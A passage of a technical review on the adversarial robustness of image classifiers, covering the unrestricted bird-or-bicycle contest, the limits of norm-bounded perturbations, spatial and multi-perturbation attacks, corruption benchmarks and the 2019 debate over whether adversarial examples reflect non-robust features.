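| Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato | December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

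The baseline trained on ImageNet's far more varied photographs did much better on rotations and shifts, but neither baseline could withstand small perturbations designed to fool it. TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable answers inside the norm ball, nearly solved the warm-up within four months. Eleven months later, Qin and Uesato's entry scored 100% in every column. Uesato also co-wrote the paper from which the organisers had taken the SPSA attack.

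These scores are weak evidence about the contest itself, because the defenders knew the attacks in advance and the attacks did not adapt to the defences. Brown and colleagues showed that a high score could mean little by writing a deliberately uninteresting defence, which added a little random noise to each image and rounded the model's output to exactly 0 or 1. The noise kept shifting the border that the Boundary attack follows, and the rounding removed the small differences from which SPSA estimates a gradient. These few lines of code completely stopped both attacks but made the classifier no better at recognising birds. They did not stop the spatial attack, which checks every rotation and shift on its list.

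The scoreboard gives no sign that Qin and Uesato relied on such a trick, and they released their code. But a perfect score could not show how their model would respond to a new photograph chosen to defeat it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), the paper that introduced TRADES, described the bird-or-bicycle threat models as unrestricted, although the changes it listed, including rotations, resizing and common corruptions, all start from an existing image.

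### No record of an opening

After Qin and Uesato's entry, the organisers wrote on the project page that they were verifying it with their advisory board and "preparing to launch the full-fledged version of the contest". The page has no later announcement and records no staked defence or prize. The code passed to Open Philanthropy. Good First Issue's directory entry for the project, *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples*, dates the last code change to 17 September 2020. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, counted 52 reported issues over the project's life and none in the year before its latest count.

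The public record does not show that the contest ever opened. It also contains no cancellation notice or explanation for the lack of news, so it would be wrong to conclude that every defence failed or that the organisers thought the problem impossible. It is still unknown whether any model could have lasted 90 days.

The contest's timetable favoured the older problem of small perturbations. The organisers would not start the main contest until somebody had beaten three fixed attacks, two of which used small perturbations. This warm-up took 15 months. The organisers expected a serious defence to handle small changes first, much as Carlini and colleagues later argued that robustness inside the norm ball was a necessary step.

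### Generated images and a competition with human judges

Song and colleagues had already shown one way to attack without a starting photograph. They trained a generative adversarial network, a program that turns random numbers into realistic images, to produce an image of a requested class y from a list of random numbers z. They then searched for a z that minimised

L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂.

The first term is small when the target classifier gives the wrong label the attacker wants. The second keeps z near a random starting point, so the search does not return the same picture each time. The third is small when a separate classifier still recognises the image as class y. The λs weight the last two terms. Because the separate classifier can also be wrong, five paid workers labelled every image, and their majority vote decided its class.

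One of the networks Song and colleagues attacked was an MNIST classifier with a mathematical certificate. For 94.2% of test digits, the certificate guaranteed that no perturbation of size up to 0.1 could cause an error, so an attack within that limit could succeed on at most 5.8%. Song and colleagues tested generated digits that already fooled the network, and reported a success rate of 88.8%, the share that people labelled as the intended digit. This rate is not comparable with the 5.8% because it does not measure how often the search for such a digit fails. The result still shows that a network with a strong guarantee inside the norm ball can misread many clear digits outside it. Song and colleagues noted that this did not break the defence, whose guarantee covered only small perturbations.

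A follow-up paper, *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019), reported that adversarial training quickly stopped Song and colleagues' method because their image generator stayed the same while the classifier changed. The same training failed against a generator that adapted to the classifier. An attack with no norm limit can therefore still be too predictable to test a defence properly.

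*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest that used human judges and received 3,007 submissions from about 100 teams. Unlike in the 2018 proposal, the organisers supplied the starting images, and teams competed only as attackers. The first two stages were scored automatically, by multiplying an attack's success rate by one score for how natural the images looked as a group and another for how close each stayed to its original. In the final, five people compared each successful attack with the original, judging whether it still showed the same thing and rating its visual quality.

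The winning team used l∞-bounded perturbations. It tried limits from 4 to 64 on the 0–255 scale and chose the smallest it expected to fool the hidden target model. The fourth- and fifth-placed teams also used l∞ limits, of 32 and 16 respectively. The fourth-placed team had tried several other methods in the first stage and chose this method because it earned a higher machine score.

The competition rewarded resemblance to the original image, partly to stop teams from submitting pictures they had found online, so this result does not mean that small perturbations are the best attack when everything is allowed. A norm limit is an easy way to preserve resemblance, but the second-placed team got almost as high a final score without one, by changing mainly the fine detail of images. Removing the norm limit from the rules had little effect while the scoring still favoured images close to a given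 starting point.

### The cost of human labels

If all 5,000 attacks by one finalist in 2021 succeeded, the organisers needed 25,000 answers to each of their two questions. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) estimated in *SCOOTER* that a properly designed online study of a single attack costs about £215, or $293. Their participants judged whether pictures looked altered, not what they showed, and the paper counts an attack as unrestricted only if people do not notice the change, so the price is only a rough guide to the cost of checking labels. A laboratory could afford one such study, but would have to pay again for each new attack.

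Cheaper substitutes for human raters were unreliable. Fazlija and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, rate the same kinds of images at a cost of at most about $4.90 per attack. It correctly flagged 95% of the images from the attack that people found most obvious, but only 29% from the one they found hardest to spot. Automated measures of image quality ranked the six attacks in almost the opposite order to people, and the most obvious attack scored best. A newer model would probably be more accurate, but it would still be rating images that attackers had designed to fool models.

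Training is a greater obstacle than testing. Adversarial training makes a new altered copy of each image on every pass through the data and gives it the original's label. With 50,000 images and 100 passes, that makes five million copies. If those labels couldn't be reused, and three people judged each copy, training one model would require 15 million answers, and the next model would need new ones. Researchers can train on synthetic images whose labels they trust, as the follow-up to Song and colleagues did, but then the model learns only from the kinds of images their generator can make.

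The proposed contest would also have produced less informative results than robust accuracy. A model that made one confident mistake in a billion images and a model that made one in every ten would both count as broken. How long each took to break might distinguish them, but that time would depend on the size of the prize and how many skilled people tried to win it. Under the standard rules, two laboratories can run the same attack on the same 10,000 test images and compare percentages.

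The proposal was nevertheless a much better test of the claim that a classifier recognises birds. Anyone with a camera could challenge that claim, and a defender could not succeed by handling only one mathematical family of changes. It was less realistic about motives, since nobody profits from passing off a bird as a bicycle, and Gilmer and colleagues had asked researchers to start from a real system under attack. A defender also could not have proved that a model met the contest's standard. The MNIST network could be certified because a norm ball has an exact definition, and nobody has one for the set of all clear pictures of a bird.

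## Whether robustness to one kind of perturbation extends to others, 2017–2021

The organisers of the bird-or-bicycle contest dropped the norm ball and had to pay for human labels instead. Other researchers kept to perturbations that a program can generate and that should not change the label, but included kinds that no single norm ball covers, such as rotations, warping and artificial snow. Their experiments tested Goodfellow's hope that a solution inside the ball would generalise. If it did, a network trained on one kind of perturbation should also do better on others.

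### Pixel distance and what people notice

If a checkerboard pattern with squares one pixel wide shifts one pixel to the right, every pixel flips between black and white, changing by the maximum of 1. In a 28 × 28 image, the change measures 784 under l0, √784 = 28 under l2 and 1 under l∞. No two images of that size can be further apart under any of these norms, yet people see the same checkerboard. By contrast, the 4 and the 9 that Goodfellow found closest together in MNIST were only 2.83 apart under l2.

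Much the same is true of photographs. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, measured two 32 × 32 photographs that had been slightly rotated or shifted. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the l2 distance from the original was at least 15.83, about nine times the maximum that an l∞ limit of 8/255 permits.

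Engineers who work on image quality knew well that l2 distance is a poor measure of visual difference. Their usual measure, mean squared error, is the squared l2 norm divided by n, ‖δ‖₂²/n. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) criticised its poor performance as a visual measure and urged engineers to consider alternatives. A standard demonstration takes copies of one photograph of Einstein and raises the contrast of one, brightens another, and blurs, heavily compresses or adds scattered black and white dots to others. The changes are adjusted to give every copy the same mean squared error, so all are equally far from the original under l2, but the high-contrast copy looks fine and the blurred one looks damaged.

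A small distance does not guarantee that two images look alike. Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people for three online studies, one each for l0, l2 and l∞. One group labelled ordinary images, a second labelled attacked images meant to fool only a network, and a third labelled images at similarly small distances meant to fool people too. In the l0 study, changing about 4% of a digit's pixels, or roughly 31 of 784, was enough to reduce people's accuracy to 3%. This does not mean that published attacks had altered the true label, as Sharif and colleagues cautioned, but a limit on distance alone does not rule that out.

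A norm ball can therefore exclude changes that people barely notice and include changes that turn one digit into another. A network that is robust inside the ball may still misclassify images with the excluded changes, and may wrongly keep the same label when an included change has altered the digit.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate an image by up to 30° and shift it by about 10% of its width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because two shifts and an angle fully describe such a change, they could try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations on each image. They counted the network as wrong if it misclassified any of the results. The table gives percentage accuracy on ordinary images and then under this attack.

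| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3 → 26.0 | 92.6 → 2.8 | 76.0 → 31.4 |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 98.7 → 1.2 | 80.2 → 6.0 | not tested |
| Random rotations and shifts | 99.5 → 95.8 | 90.0 → 58.9 | 66.0 → 32.9 |
| Worst of 10 random rotations and shifts | 99.5 → 97.3 | 91.3 → 69.2 | 76.1 → 52.8 |

Adversarial training against l∞ perturbations barely improved robustness to other kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10 and reduced it on MNIST. Shifts caused most of the reduction. When the attacker could only shift the digits, the ordinary network kept 89.8% accuracy and the adversarially trained one kept 34.1%. Gilmer and colleagues had not made this comparison with an undefended network when they tested attacks on the MNIST background.

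The attack is also easy to carry out. Ten random tries per image, with no knowledge of the network's weights, cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.1%. Projected gradient descent was much less effective, leaving accuracy at 62.7%, because the loss has many low peaks as the angle and position vary. Mądry and colleagues had trusted their robust accuracy partly because gradient attacks inside the norm ball kept reaching similar losses. Gradient attacks do not provide that reassurance for rotations, but a grid search can.

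Even a single random rotation and shift cut the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.6% to 60.9%. Such changes can occur without an attacker, as when a photograph is taken at a slight angle, so this weakness matters for reliability as well as security.

### Training on several kinds at once

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that it can be impossible to make a model robust to every kind of change by adding the missing ones to adversarial training, even in a very simple task. They used the l1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes. An l1 limit suits an attacker who changes a few values a lot, while an l∞ limit suits one who changes every value a little.

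In their task the label y is +1 or −1, and each input has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y most of the time.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with average ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α. One weak feature reveals almost nothing, but their sum has an average of α√d times y and is informative.

An l∞ attacker with a limit of 2η can move every weak feature's average from ηy to −ηy, which reverses the evidence from their sum. With many features η is tiny, so the same attacker cannot flip x₀. An l1 attacker with a limit of 2 can change x₀ from +1 to −1, but a total change of 2 barely affects a sum of size α√d. A classifier that relies on x₀ therefore withstands the l∞ attack but fails under the l1 attack, while one that relies on the sum withstands l1 but fails under l∞. Tramèr and Boneh proved that every classifier for this task has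 an average error of at least one half across the two attacks, so none does better than always answering "+1".

Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged that real photographs are not built this way, and the trade-off they measured on CIFAR-10 was milder. A network trained on l∞ perturbations of up to 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under that attack, and one trained on l1 perturbations kept 66.2% under l1 attack. If training on both had not reduced robustness to either, one network could have scored 66.2% against an attacker who picks the more damaging of the two for each image. The best jointly trained network scored 61.1%. The network trained only on l∞ scored 16.4% against the same attacker, so joint training closed most of the gap to 66.2%.

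On MNIST, training against l1, l2 and l∞ perturbations together reached only about 50% accuracy under attack. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most MNIST pixels are black, and an l∞ attacker cannot raise them above the threshold. An l1 or l2 attacker can, by changing a few pixels a lot. But the gradient below the threshold is zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. This problem, called gradient masking, made training seem to succeed until gradient-free attacks broke the network.

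Networks trained jointly on several attacks were also vulnerable to mixtures of those attacks. Tramèr and Boneh combined, for example, a rotation of half the permitted size with l∞ noise at half its limit. Such mixtures cut the accuracy of networks trained on both full-sized attacks from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attacks, so nobody could train against every mixture.

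### Attacks held out of training

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how well a defence handles attacks its designer did not train it on. Their benchmark, ImageNet-UA, uses six attacks: l1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to the compressed form of a JPEG file, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. A program optimises each distortion against the network, for instance by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

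A raw accuracy would depend on how strong each attack happened to be. Kang and colleagues therefore compared a model M with networks trained on the attack in question. For an attack A at six strengths ε₁ to ε₆, the score is

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ Acc(A, εₖ, M) / Σ ATA(A, εₖ).

Acc is the model's accuracy under attack A. ATA is the best accuracy a standard network reached at that attack strength after adversarial training against A. A score of 100 means the model does as well as if its designer had known the attack. mUAR is the average score over the six held-out attacks.

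Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on 100 of the ImageNet classes. These are some of their results, with l∞ limits on the 0–255 scale:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Score against l∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l∞, limit 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| l∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, best limit | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

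Training on l∞ perturbations improved both the l∞ score and the held-out score up to a perturbation limit of 4. As the limit increased from 8 to 16, the l∞ score kept rising while the held-out score fell. A researcher who tested only l∞ attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the decline. Training on l∞ and l2 together took twice the computation of l2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

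Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their figures also support a more favourable reading. Training on l2 perturbations more than tripled the held-out score, with gains on snow, warping and Gabor noise, which look nothing like l2 noise. This is the best evidence in these experiments for Goodfellow's hope, though the training lowered ordinary accuracy by ten points. Some methods that need less compute also helped. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved ordinary accuracy.

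An average overstates robustness, however, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi later tested an l2-trained network on the same 100 classes in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). Its accuracy was 46.1% against l∞ perturbations, 56.6% against JPEG changes and 22.8% against small displacements of pixels. In the worst case, where an attacker could use any of the paper's five attacks, its accuracy fell to 12.3%, and that of an l∞-trained network was 0.5%.

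### Excessive invariance

Most work on robustness treats a changed answer as the error, but a network can also err by keeping its answer when the picture has become something else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called this excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers, uses some to choose the class and ignores the rest. They combined the class numbers of one image with the ignored numbers of another and ran the network in reverse. The picture it produced looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first.

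That network had no defence against small perturbations. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training for lp robustness makes the problem worse. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, developed the argument. Let O(x) be the label people would give image x, with true label y, and let

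ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which O(x + δ) is a different, recognisable class.

Suppose the norm does not match human judgement, so that some harmless change to x is larger than ε*(x), the distance from x to the nearest image that people would label differently. A network trained to keep its answer only for changes up to ε*(x) may err on that harmless change. Raising the limit ε to cover it also brings in an image that people would label differently, which the network must then get wrong. No choice of ε prevents both errors. In one of their examples, an l2 change of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

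A better distance does not entirely remove the difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classification. Anyone who had such a distance could correctly label any new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The researchers tested the argument on MNIST by looking for small changes that turned one digit into another. Their program took a digit, found the nearest training image of a different class after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it within the norm limit. It made 100 examples for l0 and 100 for each l∞ limit, and one of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label.

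The program succeeded on 55 of the 100 l0 examples, changing about 26 pixels on average. Under l∞ it succeeded on 21 at a limit of 0.3 and 37 at 0.4. Editing by hand raised the success rate at 0.4 to 88%. The raters agreed unanimously on the label of almost every unmodified digit, so they were not simply careless.

Tramèr and colleagues then checked whether the networks' labels had changed to match people's. On successful l∞ examples at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained to withstand changes up to that limit never did. Even the undefended network's agreement was low, and both figures are based on few images. Clearer evidence comes from a defence with a mathematical proof of at least 87% accuracy under any l∞ change of up to 0.4. On all 100 program-made examples at that limit, the defended network gave the original digit's label 96% of the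 time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label on images that people now read as other digits.

The closest MNIST images of different digits that Goodfellow found under l∞ were 0.76 apart. An image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so balls of radius 0.4 around the two images overlap. By Goodfellow's rule that ε must not change the true class, 0.4 was too large, and a defender of the metric could fairly blame the limit instead. A smaller limit reduces the problem but does not remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained on l∞ changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended networks.

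There is less evidence for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large lp-norm perturbations. They cited work showing that changes of 25/255 to 32/255 can alter what people see in CIFAR-10 images. The usual limit of 8/255 is well below that range, so their MNIST results do not establish that ordinary CIFAR-10 defences are too invariant.

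### Training against a learned distance

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to replace pixel distance with one closer to human judgement. Their distance, LPIPS, passes two images through a neural network and compares how its internal units respond. If φ(x) is the list of those responses, suitably scaled, then

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

Training then follows Mądry and colleagues' min-max method, except that the attacker searches all images with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Laidlaw and colleagues called this perceptual adversarial training.

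They first checked the distance against human judgment. Participants saw two images for a second each and said whether the images were the same. Across seven attacks at three strengths, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This correlation uses averages for whole attacks, so it does not measure how well the distance ranks individual images.

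On the 100 ImageNet classes, the trained network withstood all five other attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for l2 training. On CIFAR-10, the best version withstood all four attacks on 27.8% of images. Training directly on those four attacks gave 21.4% and took about four times as long. But ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.8% to 71.6%, and accuracy against l∞ perturbations was 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for a network trained on them.

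These attacks were new to the network, but most of them lay inside the region it had trained on. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an unforeseen attacker more strictly, as one who can do everything the designer planned for and more. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every image vulnerable to l2 or spatial attacks was also vulnerable to their strongest attack within the LPIPS limit. Accuracy against that attack was at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet. Training on the broader ball gave partial protection against several narrower attacks but almost none against the strongest attack within it.

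### Updating a defence after deployment

Methods that train on many attacks with less computation did not solve the problem either. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposed spreading the perturbations across training instead of using all of them at every step. When Laidlaw and colleagues tried a plain version, with one randomly chosen attack per step, their CIFAR-10 network withstood all four attacks on only 0.7% of images.

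By 2024 some researchers doubted that one fixed model could ever be enough. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, cited a benchmark on which the best defence kept 3.3% accuracy under the attack that hurt it most. They proposed that defenders should expect new attacks and plan to update the model. They defined resilience as low error on known attacks, somewhat higher but still limited error on a new one, quick recovery to the lower level, and good accuracy on ordinary inputs throughout.

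This approach follows Goodfellow's 2019 call for models that keep changing, and it lets the defender respond to an attack, which the standard rules don't allow. It suits a spam or copyright filter, where the operator can observe a new trick and tolerate some losses before updating the model. It is much less useful where the first failure can do serious harm, as when a car misses a pedestrian, and an update fixes only the failures that somebody has noticed.

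Research on individual norms has continued alongside these proposals. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (October 2026) studies attacks under ℓ1, one of the norms that Tramèr and Boneh had tried to combine seven years earlier.

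## The 2019 dispute over whether small perturbations reveal a special kind of error

Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that designed changes fool a network far more easily than random noise does, and most later researchers studied the two problems separately. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argued that they are largely the same problem, because networks make enough errors in random noise that, by simple geometry, an error lies very close to the original image. Gilmer had led the 2018 criticism of the standard rules, and Carlini, another of the four authors, co-wrote the main reply to it.

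### From errors in noise to a nearby error

Suppose a linear classifier labels an image x₀ correctly, and we add to each of the image's n values a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The classifier's boundary is flat, so the points beyond it, which are all errors, form a half-space at distance d from x₀.

A noisy image crosses the boundary only if the noise moves it more than d in the one direction perpendicular to the boundary. The rest of the noise runs parallel to it and has no effect. Movement in any single direction has standard deviation σ, however many dimensions the image has. If Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, the error rate in noise is

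μ = Φ(−d/σ),

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

The distance is positive because Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative for any error rate below one half.

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies when σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is σ√n away in l2 distance, which for a CIFAR-10 image is 0.1 × √3,072, or 5.54. That is about 24 times as far away as the nearest error. With only three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 away, closer than the error. The gap between designed and random changes comes from the number of dimensions, much as in Goodfellow's 2014 argument about weighted sums.

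The formula also shows why robustness is hard to increase. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 would require cutting the error rate in the same noise from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network erred 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

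The formula could be less accurate for single images. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to a photograph of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest image with that wrong label is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

### A limit for every classifier

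The formula is exact only for linear classifiers, but a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality turns it into a limit for all of them. The original isoperimetric theorem is about fences: of all plots of land with a given area, a circular one needs the shortest fence. In the Gaussian version, the probability that a noisy image lands in the set of errors takes the place of area, and the half-space takes the place of the circle. It is the shape that keeps noisy images as far from an error as possible. If a classifier errs on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then

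median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With a 1% error rate and σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the classifier's design.

Ford and colleagues estimated this median for five networks, using 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found it already close to the limit. Reshaping the boundary could therefore increase it only slightly. To move errors much farther from noisy images, a defence would have to make fewer errors in noise. Training on noise does not easily achieve that. One CIFAR-10 network trained with σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

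The theorem is about noisy images, but the standard rules start from clean ones, which can in principle be far from every error even when their noisy copies are not. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is one example. It resists small l∞ changes by ignoring pixel values below a threshold, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. For photographs, Ford and colleagues therefore measured a strong link between noise and small perturbations but did not prove it.

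### Corrupted images as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues recommended that anyone proposing a defence also test it on a benchmark of corrupted images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) had introduced one called ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions include noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and JPEG compression. They are synthetic distribution shifts, made by a program that alters existing images, so the benchmark does not measure how a network handles new, unmodified photographs. Networks are not supposed to train on the benchmark's corruptions.

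To score a classifier on corruption c, Hendrycks and Dietterich added up its error rates E over the five severities s and divided by the total for AlexNet:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, scored 76.7%. The improvement came from better general accuracy. When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the additional errors that corruption caused, ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet.

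The benchmark measures average performance on changes that no attacker chose, so it is easier to use than robust accuracy, which depends on how well an attack searches for errors. Ford and colleagues also showed that it could expose false claims of robustness. They tested several ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression and random resizing, and none improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

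Noise is still an imperfect test of a defence. The MNIST network would fail it despite withstanding strong attacks inside its norm ball. A defence can also fail in its own threat model and still make a network more stable. Engstrom and colleagues broke adversarial logit pairing in 2018, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found that, on a smaller version of ImageNet, it made a network's predictions change 41% less often as an image gradually tilted, brightened or blurred.

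Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the benchmark, to compare an ordinary network with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and with one trained on Gaussian noise. The table shows percentage accuracy averaged over the five severities.

| Training | All corruptions | Shot noise | Glass blur | JPEG compression | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
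| Ordinary | 76.3 | 59.3 | 51.1 | 77.2 | 90.4 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial, l∞ | 80.9 | 82.8 | 80.2 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| Gaussian noise, σ up to 0.1 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 79.6 | 90.0 | 71.5 | 58.9 |

Adversarial training helped the network a great deal with noise and blur, which supports the argument that small perturbations and noise expose the same weakness. But it also made the network much worse on fog and changes in contrast, which neither robust accuracy nor a test on noisy images would have shown.

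Such scores can depend on details that people hardly notice. One ImageNet network trained on noise classified 57% of images correctly under the most severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% on the benchmark's copies of the noisy images, which had been saved as lightly compressed JPEG files.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ford and colleagues explained how close the errors are, but not why networks make errors in noise at all. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) pointed out this gap in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and that networks learn these patterns because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.

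In their definition, a feature is any number f(x) that can be computed from an image x. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps the network classify ordinary images but misleads it under attack.

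To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a new class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other, every class moves to the next one on the list, so that all dogs become frogs.
3. Use projected gradient descent to find a perturbation, with an l2 size of at most 0.5, that makes the network see the new class.
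4. Give the altered image the new label.
5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the second version looks like dogs labelled "frog". A new network trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one could have learned nothing from them about real frogs. Accuracy was 63.3% with random new labels and 95.3% with the original data. On a set of ImageNet animals in nine groups, accuracy was 64.4% with the second version and 87.9% with random new labels.

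The lower figures are the stronger evidence. When the new labels are random, a perturbation towards "frog" might add a trace of a visible frog feature, and the new network could learn from that. In the second version, the visible features strongly indicate the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would classify every real dog as a frog.

Ilyas and colleagues also did the reverse, building images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had 85.4% accuracy on unperturbed photographs and 21.9% under l2 attacks of size up to 0.5. Under the same attacks, a network trained the same way on the original images had 0% accuracy, and an adversarially trained network had 70.9%. Because changing only the training images reduced the vulnerability, the training data must account for part of it.

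The two 2019 explanations are compatible. Noise would obscure faint patterns first, so a network that relies on them should do badly both in noise and under attack. Under either explanation, errors inside the norm ball are not a separate defect that better engineering would remove. But Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that every adversarial example comes from relying on faint patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and new networks could not learn anything useful from them. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

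### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, including one by Gilmer and Hendrycks. They accepted the main finding but saw it as a special case of a familiar principle, that networks rely on superficial patterns and fail when something disturbs them. Small perturbations disturb some of these patterns, and weather, blur and noise disturb others. Gilmer and Hendrycks urged researchers to stop concentrating on one kind of change, and called lp robustness "mostly detached from security and real-world robustness".

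They wrote, as evidence of harm, that adversarial training had reduced accuracy on fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. In the detailed results of Ford and colleagues, those figures are for the most severe level of contrast. On the most severe fog, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2%. The mistake does not weaken the argument that adversarial training can do harm, since the true loss on fog was slightly larger.

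In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), Ilyas and his co-authors fully agreed that lp-bounded perturbations are "a very small subset" of the changes a model should withstand. But they had used small perturbations to test whether networks rely on patterns that people cannot perceive, which did not require the perturbations to resemble real attacks or weather. If networks also relied on other patterns that make no sense to people, that would support their thesis. They added that most researchers had regarded errors in noise as a shortcoming that better models would overcome, so the principle was less widely accepted than the comment implied.

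The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about what researchers should study next. The description "mostly detached" goes too far. In the paper that Gilmer had co-written earlier that year, adversarial training raised average accuracy on corrupted images by 4.6 points, and he and his co-writers expected the two kinds of robustness to improve together. The fog and contrast results show that the benefit is uneven, but they provide no evidence about security because no attacker chose the corruptions. The security half of the claim still rested on the 2018 argument about what attackers do.

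### Fine detail and broad patterns

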